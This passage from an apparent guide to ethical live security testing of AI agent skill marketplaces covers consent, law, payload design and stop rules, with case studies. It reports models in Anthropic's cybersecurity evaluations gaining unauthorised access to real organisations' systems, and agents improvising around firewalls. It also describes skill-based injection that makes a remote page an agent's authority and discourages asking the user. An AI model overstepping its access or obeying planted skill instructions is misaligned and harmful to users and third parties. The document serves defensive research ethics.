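Respect for Persons means that people take part voluntarily, after learning what the study involves. It also covers people whom the study affects but doesn't target. In the United States, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without it, and the researchers tell people afterwards where appropriate. A platform can sometimes consent for its customers if asking each one is impracticable.

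Beneficence requires researchers to identify the likely harms and benefits for everyone affected, reduce the harms and prepare for things to go wrong. Only benefits to society count, so a researcher can't offset a risk to users with publicity for the company or a better chance of publication.

Under the Justice principle, researchers should place the burden of a test on people because the research question requires them, not because they are easy to reach. Dittrich and Kenneally include technical competence among the traits that researchers shouldn't target arbitrarily. AIR's decision to aim its ad at non-programmers is defensible if its claim was about non-programmers, but not if they were chosen because they were the easiest to fool.

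The fourth principle, Respect for Law and Public Interest, requires researchers to check which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and answer for the results. As a rule of thumb, *Bit by Bit*'s section on this principle suggests that researchers ask whether they would be comfortable seeing their procedures on the front page of their home-town newspaper.

### Applying the principles to a proposal

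Suppose a small security company wants to show that most people who install a skill will let it read their email even when it doesn't need to. The company plans to publish a calendar skill on a public marketplace for two weeks and buy ads aimed at office workers. The skill will ask for access to the user's inbox. If the user agrees, the skill will send the company the user's email address but won't read any email. The company expects about 2,000 installations. It plans to write to everyone afterwards, and to tell the marketplace on the day it publishes the results. It is also about to launch a product that monitors agents' permissions.

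The proposal makes a clear claim about people, so testing scanners or the company's own agents wouldn't settle it. However, it conflicts with Respect for Persons. Nobody has consented, and the company can't show that requiring consent would make the research impracticable, because volunteers with invented inboxes could face the same request. The risk may also be more than minimal, since a mistake in the skill could expose the inbox, including messages from people who never installed anything.

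The test could benefit users, since agent makers could use the result to redesign the permission request. But the company could get that result without collecting 2,000 email addresses, and collecting them would create a new risk that someone steals the list. The product launch doesn't count as a benefit.

The company also chose its participants poorly. It picked office workers because ads reach them cheaply, but its claim is about everyone who installs skills. This is unfair to the office workers and makes the result less useful.

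The company has not yet checked the marketplace's terms or the privacy laws that apply where its users live. It also plans to wait until publication day to tell the marketplace, which gives the staff no chance to object or stop the test. A newspaper story about how it tricked office workers into opening their inboxes would probably embarrass the company.

The reviewer should reject the proposal. The company should ask the marketplace and the agent's maker for anonymous totals of how often people approve email access for existing skills, and run the volunteer study to find out which wording makes people refuse. It can propose a live test again if those results leave a specific question open and the agent's maker says the answer would change its design. The new proposal would need the marketplace's agreement and an independent ethics review, and the skill could not gain access to anyone's inbox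 or collect email addresses.

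## Get permission: consent, ethics review and the law

A marketplace's agreement and an ethics board's approval are separate permissions, and neither replaces the consent of the people whose agents run the skill. A test that has all three can still break the law in a country where one of those people lives.

### Who can permit what

A marketplace operator can let a researcher publish a test skill, waive its rule against misleading listings and promise not to ban the account, but it has no authority over the computers where people install the skill. The Menlo Report accepts that a platform can sometimes consent for its customers, but a marketplace operator doesn't know what else is on a user's machine or whose data the agent can reach. A line about "security research" in the terms of service doesn't solve this either, because few users read the terms and those who do wouldn't learn what a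 particular test involves.

Similarly, other parties can waive only their own objections. Repository maintainers can accept a file into their collection, an agent's maker can waive its terms of use, and a brand's owner can license its name.

Users can normally consent to tests on their own computers and accounts. On a work computer, the employer decides who may have access, so an employee who agrees to a test may be breaking company policy. Even if every user AIR reached on a corporate account had consented, AIR would probably have needed the employers' permission too. Researchers who recruit volunteers should ask whether the computer and every account connected to the agent belong to the volunteer, and turn away anyone who isn't sure.

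Companies also hold data that belongs to other people. AI Engineer's *How AI agents turn ordinary security bugs into infrastructure breaches* (2025) records a talk by Rene Brandel, whose company Casco sells security testing for agents. His team spent up to 30 minutes on each of 16 live agents built by other startups in the same investment programme, and broke into seven. He said they wanted "a splashy headline" for their own launch. Through one agent they obtained a user's email address, and through another they reached all of a company's customer data. Brandel says the startups have fixed the flaws, but he doesn't mention asking anyone beforehand. The founders could have authorised an attack on their software, but it is much less clear that they could have allowed Brandel's team to read their customers' records.

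### When research ethics allows deception

The conditions set out earlier for waiving consent, such as minimal risk and an explanation afterwards, come from the US rules for federally funded research. Private companies that take no federal money usually don't have to follow these rules, but the rules are a sensible standard for judging a live demonstration.

Minimal risk means the likely harm is no greater than what people meet in daily life. A skill whose script sends one fixed message with no personal information might qualify. CertiK's skill wouldn't have qualified if it had been meant for strangers, because it contained a real security hole.

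Researchers are most likely to stretch the condition that getting consent must be impracticable. A study of whether people read warnings may meet this condition, but a study of whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction doesn't. Researchers also can't call consent impracticable just because they expect people to refuse.

Some low-risk studies are exempt from full review, but deception usually rules this out. For one common category of behavioural study, the federal rules allow an exemption only if participants agree in advance that the researchers may mislead them. *Exempt Categories* (2024), the policy of HFC, a college in Michigan, is stricter and exempts no study that may deceive its subjects. Researchers also can't decide for themselves that their study is exempt. At the University of Arizona, a designated member of the review board makes that decision (*Guidance Exempt/MR Research*,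 2024).

Asking users to consent in advance to a future deception could work well on a marketplace. The operator could invite users to join a panel and tell them that, within the next six months, a harmless test skill may appear among their search results. People would probably be more careful for a week or two and then forget. Because the panel would attract unusually security-minded users, its results wouldn't show how the whole public behaves, but researchers could still use it to compare two versions of a warning without testing on live users.

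The last condition is debriefing, and researchers should plan how they will tell users about the test while designing it, before they ask a board for a waiver. A researcher who collects no contact details can't write to users later, so the explanation has to appear when the payload runs, as O'Reilly's message did.

### The "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux

The best-known case of security researchers testing people without permission involved the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Developers propose changes, called patches, by email, and maintainers review them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to show that someone could get a security flaw through that review.

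Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, say they used a tool to find three places in the Linux code that were one condition short of a vulnerability. For each, they wrote a patch of fewer than five lines that fixed a genuine minor bug but also supplied the missing condition. They emailed these patches to the Linux community without saying who they were. Once a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct one.

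They said they had done this safely, since no flawed patch entered the kernel, they collected no personal data, and the maintainers ended up with three real fixes. They said they hadn't thought of it as research on people because they were studying a process. They admitted wasting maintainers' time, and said they had kept the patches short to limit this.

They also pointed to a 2013 project, co-authored by Lu, that got a malicious app past Apple's review. Apple later strengthened its defences. That project is a better model for marketplace tests than their Linux study because the team installed the app only on their own devices and withdrew it from the store after a few minutes.

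People objected as soon as Lu posted the paper's abstract in November 2020. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had already accepted the paper, but its chairs then asked the authors to consult their university's ethics board. The board decided that the study wasn't human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper.

In April 2021 the same group sent patches from an unrelated project. The kernel's developers suspected another experiment, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the whole university. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the researchers apologised and said the developers were reverting and re-examining 190 earlier patches unrelated to the study. Three patches of under five lines each had led to this re-review, and a commenter under LWN's *The TAB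 report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the Linux Foundation's advisory board thanked for helping with it.

In the open letter, the group also explains that it didn't ask the maintainers for permission because they would then have been watching for the patches. But researchers can get approval from someone other than the people they plan to deceive. When they withdrew the paper, Wu and Lu (2021) accepted that they should have asked the community's leaders beforehand to approve the goals and methods.

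The April patches had also led the conference to investigate the paper in detail, and the authors withdrew it before a planned vote on retracting it. IEEE S&P (2021) concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, whether or not they counted as research subjects. The programme committee objected to the deception, the lack of debriefing and the risk of putting bugs into critical software. It also found that the ethics board had received too little detail about the experiment, which makes the board's ruling a weak defence. The committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced science at least as good, with far less potential for harm.

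The study was also poor science. Of the five patches the committee traced, one was unrelated and sent by accident, one was valid and went into the kernel, and three were flawed. Developers rejected the flawed patches, though not necessarily because they had noticed the flaws. The committee called the paper's description of these events ambiguous and in places misleading, and found no convincing evidence for the paper's main claims.

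The Linux kernel community has since published *Researcher Guidelines*, which allow anyone to study public code and mailing lists but require developers' explicit agreement for research on the developers themselves. Developers who accept patches have agreed to receive good-faith contributions, but not deliberately flawed ones.

The same distinction applies to AIR's June test, in which the maintainers of a popular repository spent a few days reviewing a skill that AIR intended to turn against the skill's users. Those maintainers don't work under the kernel's rules, but they had no more reason than the kernel's maintainers to expect a deliberate trap. AIR also went further than Wu and Lu, who planned to stop before anyone applied their patches.

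Another commenter at LWN questioned whether this kind of deception is serious, comparing it to the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff, who don't consent individually either. A third replied that someone senior at the company has authorised those emails, and that employees have accepted rules about using its systems. I find no equivalent authority on a public marketplace.

 

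### The undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

An ethics committee reviewed a University of Zurich study beforehand, but the study still went badly. The researchers wanted to know whether AI-written arguments change people's minds, so they tested them on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, the researchers' accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

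Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces the researchers' defence. They said telling people that an AI had written the comments would have made the study unfeasible, and that a researcher had checked each comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

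A university spokeswoman said the committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database. The advice wasn't binding. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators say the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

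Many of the forum's members were furious when the moderators told them about the experiment in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit prepared legal demands against the researchers, who then decided not to publish, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin.

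The researchers had a better argument for secrecy than most people who plan a live demonstration, because they were studying how unsuspecting people respond. But they had alternatives. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, and noted that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Testing on live users also doesn't guarantee good data. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, says the study didn't control for other bots, trolls or deleted posts.

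Approval of a marketplace test covers only the design the reviewers saw. If a researcher wants to add an ad campaign, extend the listing by a week or make the payload return an email address, the reviewers need to assess that change before it goes live.

### Ethics review for a company without a board

Most companies that test agent marketplaces have no ethics board, but they can get an outside review. Commercial review boards assess studies for a fee, though they mostly handle medical research. A company can also work with a university researcher, in which case the university's board will usually have to review the project. Both options take time, so the company should apply before it sets a start date for the test.

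This kind of board may know a lot about consent but little about agents. IEEE S&P warns that many ethical problems in security research are unfamiliar to such boards and that their approval doesn't settle whether a study is ethical. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues describe a proposal in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* for federated boards that would review security studies at an early stage. Until such boards are widely available, a company could add its own panel: an outside security engineer who can read the skill, someone experienced in research on people, and a lawyer. The panel's members shouldn't have a stake in the product launch, and they need the power to stop the test.

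The application should include the skill itself, the exact message it sends back, any ads, the planned debriefing and the less intrusive tests the company considered. It should also name the people who never install the skill but may have to deal with it, such as maintainers and corporate security teams. Reviewers can't judge any of this if the application says only "we will publish a harmless skill".

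### What the security conferences require

Researchers who submit to one of the four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS) face another review, under rules that differ by conference. This review comes after the test, too late to protect the users involved.

USENIX Security has gone furthest, making an ethics section mandatory for every paper in 2025. According to Hantke and colleagues, it rejected more than 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mostly for lacking an ethics section. IEEE S&P set up a research ethics committee after the Linux affair. The committee can reject a paper regardless of its technical merit, even if a university board approved the research. Both authors and reviewers can refer a submission to it. The conference also encourages authors to consult the Menlo Report, which the Department of Homeland Security has since archived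 and not replaced.

CCS and NDSS have ethics policies too, but the four conferences haven't agreed on a common standard. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees complained that the policies are complex and change from year to year. Some feared that more rules would only encourage authors to have a language model write the ethics section. A researcher should read the current call for papers before the test begins, because it's too late to add consent or a debriefing plan once the experiment is over.

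None of this binds a company that publishes on its own blog. O'Reilly announced his results on X, and AIR published its own write-up. Tests like theirs get an ethics review only if the company chooses to seek one.

### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is a separate offence to intentionally damage a computer by sending it code, where damage means impairing data or making a system less available. Researchers who use a harmless payload should avoid the second offence, but the first is a more serious worry because even an email address counts as information.

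Permission obtained by deception may not count, which would weaken a researcher's defence that users authorised the test by installing the skill and, in some tests, clicking "Allow". In *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), a case about stored email under a related law, a federal appeals court held that a provider's consent did not protect people who had obtained it with an invalid subpoena. A court might likewise reject the consent of a user who approved a request because the web address looked like the marketplace's own. It is uncertain how a court would treat a harmless test skill.

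In May 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer.

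A live demonstration only partly fits that description. Using a harmless payload and promptly reporting the problem to those who can fix it both help. A company whose test is also a marketing campaign would have difficulty meeting the word "solely". A prosecutor could also doubt that a researcher designed the test to avoid harm if a test on volunteers could have answered the same question.

The policy guides federal prosecutors, but the department can change it, and it gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, or private parties who sue. Under the federal Act, a company can generally sue if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an incident can count towards that sum. If a corporate security team investigates a harmless callback as a possible intrusion, the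 cost could pass $5,000 quite quickly.

### Britain and the European Union

Researchers can't control which countries a public skill's users are in. O'Reilly's skill reached developers in seven countries, so legal advice on American law alone isn't enough.

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if they cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised, even if they do no damage. Consent has to come from someone entitled to control the access, who may well be the employer in the case of a work computer. As originally passed, the Act has no defence for security research or the public interest.

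Security companies have campaigned for years for a statutory defence for researchers who find and report flaws, and in December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one. Unless such a defence is in force on the day of the test, a researcher has to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case wouldn't be in the public interest. Even a new defence might not cover publishing a skill that strangers install without knowing about the research.

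The EU has no common exemption for researchers. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise serious cases of breaking into a system without permission, and some states have added their own protections for researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for flaws without the owner's permission, if they mean no harm, do only what is necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's agreement.

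Portugal created an exemption for security researchers in December 2025, but its conditions poorly suit a live demonstration. Researchers must be looking for vulnerabilities they didn't create, and may not use phishing, other social engineering or malware. A test skill depends on a misleading listing, and the researcher has written the dangerous part. Laws of this kind give much less protection to researchers who persuade strangers to install a new flaw than to those who find existing flaws in other people's systems.

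### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes for other companies, publishes two standard versions. The older one covers ordinary software. The newer one, introduced in January 2026, covers research on AI systems, including research into unwanted behaviour that might not count as a traditional security flaw (HackerOne, 2026).

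Organisations that adopt the AI version of HackerOne's safe harbour agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the organisation owns or controls, so it doesn't cover a live demonstration on a stranger's laptop. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* adds that adopting either version doesn't extend the list of systems a researcher may test.

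| Policy | What it covers | Does it authorise tests on strangers' agents? |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, ordinary software | Good-faith research on systems that the programme lists | No |
| HackerOne, AI research | Good-faith research on AI systems the organisation owns or controls | No |
| IBM (2025) | Good-faith research designed to avoid harm to individuals, the public and IBM | No; IBM can't authorise access to other people's computers |
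| Agoragentic, an agent marketplace | Invites reports but grants no safe harbour | No; it also bars social engineering and tests on sellers without permission |

OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report flaws in its own systems, and sets detailed rules through its bug bounty programme, which pays for such reports. This invitation doesn't cover its customers' computers. Researchers should also check whether a policy protects their account from a ban. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

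The gap is unlikely to close, because a company can waive only its own legal claims. A marketplace could still help by publishing rules for upload tests that cover which account to use, how to notify staff privately, and how to keep the listing away from ordinary users. Researchers could then test the marketplace's checks with clear permission. Agoragentic already asks researchers to use their own accounts, agents and listings, but it doesn't promise them legal protection.

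### Ads and other people's names

Paid ads are also subject to consumer protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, Britain and the EU have similar laws, and a company can't assume that a research purpose excuses a misleading ad. The risk is greater if the company is also promoting a security product. Advertising platforms have their own rules against deception and can close an advertiser's account for breaking them, so a researcher who wants to run an ad like AIR's should ask the platform first.

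Using a well-known brand creates trademark risk. A skill can usually name the product it works with, but a listing that suggests the brand's owner made or approved it may infringe the trademark. A lookalike web address is harder to defend, and both O'Reilly and AIR used one. The brand's owner may be able to take the address away through arbitration, which could disable the test or its debriefing page partway through the study. Researchers can avoid most of this risk by inventing a brand and using an address that imitates nobody. If the test is about impersonation itself, they should get the brand owner's written permission.

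## Design the test to be small, harmless and easy to stop

Once a researcher has permission for a live demonstration, they design the payload first, because every later safeguard is weaker if nobody can switch the payload off. The audience, number of installs, monitoring, stop rule and removal all depend on the payload.

### The payload

The payload should do only what is needed to prove the attack worked. Usually a short script is enough, one that shows the user a message and sends a single fixed callback with no identifying information. It shouldn't open files, change settings, install software or persist after a restart.

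The script should also be off by default. Before it does anything else, it checks with the researcher's server whether the test is running, and it quits unless the reply is yes. The researcher can then end the test on every computer at once by shutting down the server. The script must treat the reply only as a yes or a no, never as instructions, so that a stranger who later gains control of the server can do no more than switch the harmless message back on. Each check reveals the computer's IP address, so the script should also contain an expiry date, after which it stops contacting the server.

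AIR's June test used a much more flexible design, in which the skill sent agents to a web page that AIR could rewrite at any time. Johannes Hoppe, of the training and consulting firm Agentic.Schule, read the skill's file and explains in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) that its text made that page the final authority on installation, let agents install what they needed and discouraged them from bothering the user about it. AIR could have ended the test in minutes by changing the page again, but it had also given strangers' agents a lot of discretion.

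### Why "harmless" is harder to guarantee with agents

An agent chooses how to carry out an instruction and may choose differently each time, whereas an ordinary test program follows the same steps on every computer, apart from some differences in set-up. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that when the security company Island asked Claude Code for a free skill, the agent recommended a legitimate repository in one run but also passed on the installation steps for a malicious one. In other runs, it inspected the same malicious repository and refused to recommend it.

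Agents also try to fix errors. If a test script fails because software is missing, an agent may install it. If a firewall blocks the callback, the agent may look for a way around it. So the script should use only what is already on the computer, and it should finish without an error message even when it can't reach the server.

This improvising happens within reach of the user's passwords and logged-in accounts, and often on an employer's network. In August 2026, researchers reported that documentation files on more than 100 websites pointed agents to code that the agents then installed automatically. A few dozen companies, some of them in the Fortune 500, ran the researchers' proof-of-concept code, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026). The code ran after the companies' agents read a web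 page, without anyone having to choose a suspicious add-on.

An agent may also copy instructions to places the researcher can't reach. Many agents keep a memory file that they read at the start of each session. *Weaponizing autonomy*, from the security vendor ThreatDown, warns that text a malicious skill writes there may remain after the user deletes the skill. A test skill would have no reason to write to memory, but an agent that summarises its work may save part of the skill's text without being asked. If a user installs a skill inside a project folder and then shares the folder, colleagues' agents may load the skill too.

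The proposal should describe the skill as "harmless in 3,000 runs on these agents and these models" rather than just "harmless", so that a reviewer can check the claim.

### Birsan's packages and an audience that had agreed

Alex Birsan's 2021 research shows how to choose targets that can give permission. Companies often write their own software packages for internal use. Birsan found that if someone published a package with the same name on a public registry, some companies' systems would fetch the public one instead. He uploaded such packages, each with a disclaimer, to three registries. MacRumors (2021) reports that they ran inside more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, without anyone having to be tricked.

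Birsan says the packages sent back the username, the computer's name and the folder they ran in, and that he could also see the IP address. That is more data than a bare callback would send, and a username can identify an employee, but a company's security team needed those details to find the affected machine.

He also said that every organisation he targeted had agreed to security testing, through a public bug bounty programme or by private arrangement. He earned over $130,000 from these companies, according to Telangana Today's *Researcher enters servers of 35 tech companies, runs code* (2021). The companies owned the computers, so they could agree to tests on them.

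Birsan's method carried some risk to others. His packages sat on public registries, where a stranger could download one, and PayPal's permission didn't cover that stranger. The main protection for strangers was the packages' names, since few people outside a company would look for a package named after one of its internal tools.

A marketplace researcher can borrow this design if a company agrees to be tested. The researcher could publish a skill named after a tool that only the company's staff use, and the server could answer yes only to requests from the company's network. The result would apply only to that company, but nobody outside it would run the payload.

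### Why a public audience is hard to limit

Without such an arrangement, the researcher can at least keep the skill from becoming more popular than the test requires by not advertising it, inflating its download count, using a famous brand or placing it in a well-known collection. A skill for a dull, specialised task will also attract fewer people than a free landing-page designer.

An unadvertised skill can still reach users, because agents now search for add-ons themselves. Island's researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free add-on that would connect to Walmart. Both recommended the same malicious repository first, although nobody had shown them a link to it. Help Net Security reports that more than 600 listings for that campaign's repositories appeared on public registries. Some registries automatically copy a repository's description, including its download link.

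A researcher therefore can't assume that a listing will stay on the marketplace where it was posted, or that the people who install it resemble the people who browse there. The payload has to enforce the limit. If the server authorizes only the first few installations that contact it, it doesn't matter much where later ones come from.

### How many installs the claim needs

The right number depends on whether the researcher wants to show that something can happen or to measure how often it does.

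Suppose a researcher expects, from private tests, that one install in ten will run the payload. The chance that none of 29 installs runs it is 0.9^29, or a little under 5 per cent, so with 29 installs the researcher has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing the payload run at least once. If the true rate is one in 100, the researcher needs 299 installs for the same chance.

These are upper limits. If one install in ten runs the payload, the first run takes ten installs on average, and the researcher can stop there. But a researcher who stops at the first success can't report a rate. If the third install runs the payload, that doesn't mean a third of all users would run it.

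Measuring a rate takes more people. To estimate it to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, a researcher needs about 385 users. The standard formula is 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², which comes to just over 384. The 0.25 is the worst case, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

That figure assumes a random sample, in which everyone in the population has the same chance of being picked. But people who install a skill are self-selected. They saw the ad, liked the name or trusted the star count, and such people may be quicker than others to click "Allow".

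More installs don't correct a skewed sample. Say half of all agent users would approve a certain request, but 70 per cent of those who respond to an ad would. A test on 385 of the ad's responders will probably give a result between 65 and 75 per cent. A test on 26,000 of them will give almost exactly 70 per cent, which looks more certain but is still 20 points too high for agent users in general. Weighting can sometimes correct the skew, but here the researchers would have to know each stranger's job, experience and so on. Collecting that would make the test more intrusive, and the correction would still miss whatever they hadn't thought to ask about.

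Each extra user adds to the expected harm. The table is based on the assumption that each user's agent runs the payload once, and that one run in 1,000 has a side effect, such as a crashed session or a false alarm at someone's workplace.

| Users | Margin of error, if the sample were random | Expected side effects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | About 18 points | 0.03 | 3 per cent |
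| 385 | 5 points | 0.4 | 32 per cent |
| 26,000 | 0.6 points | 26 | Almost certain |

Increasing the test from 385 users to 26,000, the number AIR claims, narrows the margin of error, but self-selection has already made that margin unreliable. It also exposes more people to side effects. One that affects one user in 1,000 probably wouldn't occur among 385 users but would occur about 26 times among 26,000.

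Private testing sets only a rough upper limit on the rate of side effects. If a payload runs n times without side effects, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by n. After 100 clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean nearly 800 side effects among 26,000 users but only about one among 29. Supporting a claim of less than one in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 clean runs, and the claim would apply only to set-ups like the ones the researcher tried.

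Side effects may also reach many users at once. If an agent's maker releases an update that handles the test script badly, everyone on that version has the problem on the same day. It's safer to allow five runs, wait a day, check the results and then allow the rest.

### Monitoring and the stop rule

A cap works only if someone notices when the test reaches it. skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), the listing for AIR's skill, gives 2 May as the date the skill first appeared and showed about 27,500 installs by 7 July. That averages around 17 an hour, though install counters are imperfect. At that rate, which an ad would increase, a test capped at 29 installs would reach its cap in under two hours. If the researcher left it running overnight, it would have nearly 140 installs after eight hours.

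The server should enforce the cap automatically, and someone should be on call the whole time the listing is public to watch for callbacks that look wrong, complaints on the listing and copies of the skill elsewhere. If no one can monitor the listing overnight, the researchers should take it down in the evening.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that reached real systems unnoticed. Anthropic told its models that they were working in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, Irregular, the machines were online. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Software that one model published was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The earliest incident happened in April,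 but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs after a similar failure at OpenAI. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review and contacted the affected organisations four days later. Anthropic concluded that it would have found the problem sooner if it had checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs in real time. Any rehearsal of a marketplace test that is meant to be private needs the same checks.

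The researcher should write the stop rule before publishing the skill, while there are no exciting results to protect. For the 29-install test, it could require stopping at the first confirmed run on a user's computer, at the 29th install or after 48 hours, whichever comes first. Other events should end the test immediately:

- any callback that differs from the fixed message, or repeated callbacks from one installation
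- a complaint from a user, the marketplace or a company's security team
- a copy of the skill on a site the researcher doesn't control
- a monitoring failure, even a short one

The last condition matters because a researcher who can't see the test doesn't know whether any of the others has been met. It is easy to find excuses for ignoring it, since nothing has visibly gone wrong.

More than one person should have the power to stop the test, and at least one of them should have no stake in the results. Stopping should take one action that the team has practised. If the team wants to restart, the people who approved the test should first review what happened. The research team shouldn't be the one to decide whether a user's complaint is a misunderstanding.

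### Removal

Delisting a skill, even quickly, doesn't remove installed copies. In August 2026, the security company Zenity Labs reported a password-stealing campaign on skills.sh. The marketplace's owner, Vercel, and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. But anyone who had installed one of the skills still had to delete it by hand, as TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* also reports.

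The researcher can publish a final version of the test skill that contains only an explanation of the test and directions for removing it, as O'Reilly did. Having the skill delete itself would mean telling strangers' agents to delete files, which is riskier than leaving an inert skill in place. Users who don't update will keep the old version, so its expiry date has to end the test for them.

Other people's copies are harder to remove. Anyone can fork (copy) a public repository, and deleting a file from the original doesn't delete it from the forks. Directories also keep their own pages. Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) offers AIR's skill with a ready-made installation command and shows 30,624 installs. If that number comes from the same counter as the one on skills.sh, people or their agents kept installing the skill after early July, even though AIR had published its results by then.

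They could do so because the skill was still available. On 23 September, three months after AIR published its report on 22 June 2026, Hoppe found the skill's file still in the repository that had accepted it, with its links still pointing to AIR's lookalike domain. In early November, the independent directory Claude Marketplaces still listed the skill on its page for the repository, *wshobson/agents*, and gave 27 October as the repository's last update. The page doesn't show whether the maintainers have since changed the links inside the file. By then the repository had grown to about 41,800 stars, so it looked even more reputable than when AIR submitted the skill.

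AIR can't delete the file on its own, because the maintainers control the repository. It can propose the deletion the way it proposed the skill, and it can explain the test on the page behind the link. A researcher using someone else's repository should agree on a removal date with the maintainers before the test starts.

Leftover copies can also help criminals. Since July 2026, attackers have been copying well-known skills, adding words such as "improved" to their names and hiding a password stealer inside. AIR investigated the campaign and counted 487 infected public repositories on 26 November, according to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*. A test skill that works well and has thousands of installs would be an attractive one for these attackers to copy.

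### Keeping the test domain

The researcher must keep control of any web address in the skill for as long as copies of the skill may exist, which in practice means indefinitely. Otherwise a stranger could take the address over, as AIR did with the abandoned links in its SkillJacking project. The new owner could send agents fresh instructions through a skill like AIR's, whereas a yes-or-no payload would only let them bring back the test message, and only until the expiry date.

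SiliconANGLE reports that AIR's researchers have counted more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations in total, that take instructions from unverified outside sources. A forgotten test domain would be another such source.

The simplest way to keep the test's address from lapsing is to use a subdomain of the company's main website, which the company is unlikely to let expire. A subdomain makes the test easier to recognise, but few users look up who owns an address, and those who do deserve an honest answer. If the test needs a separate domain, the company should register it in its own name rather than an employee's, pay for several years in advance and turn on automatic renewal. Startups close and get bought, so the plan should also name an organisation that has agreed to take over the domain if that happens.

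## Count who was reached and protect their data

Researchers rarely know how many people a live demonstration reached, though readers tend to take the headline number as a count of people. The researchers' figures come from the marketplace's counters and the callbacks to their own server. To get much closer to a count of people, they would have to collect more personal data from strangers.

### Units that headlines merge

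Press reports often swap the units below for one another. (A mirror is a copy of a whole registry that someone else runs.)

| Unit | How to measure it | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | Traffic records for the listing | Search-engine robots, reloads | Agents that install without opening the page |
| Downloads | Files the server sent | Mirrors, scanners, build servers, scripts that fake popularity | Copies from caches and other sites |
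| Installs | Reports from the installation tool | Repeat installs, several skills installed at once | Users who turned reporting off |
| Runs | Callbacks from the payload | Daily use, retries, scanners' test machines | Computers whose firewall blocked the callback |
| Agents | A separate identifier for each agent | One person with several agents, reinstallation | Agents that share an identifier |
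| Accounts | Distinct logins or email addresses | People with a work and a personal account | People who share an account |
| People | Contact with each person | Very little, if the researcher checks identities | Anyone who doesn't reply |

Downloads are the easiest unit to find but among the least informative. According to npm's *numeric precision matters*, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, counts every package file its servers send, including those sent to automated build servers, mirrors and robots that download everything for analysis. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* explains that PyPI, the registry for Python packages, doesn't display download counts, partly because they are "highly inaccurate".

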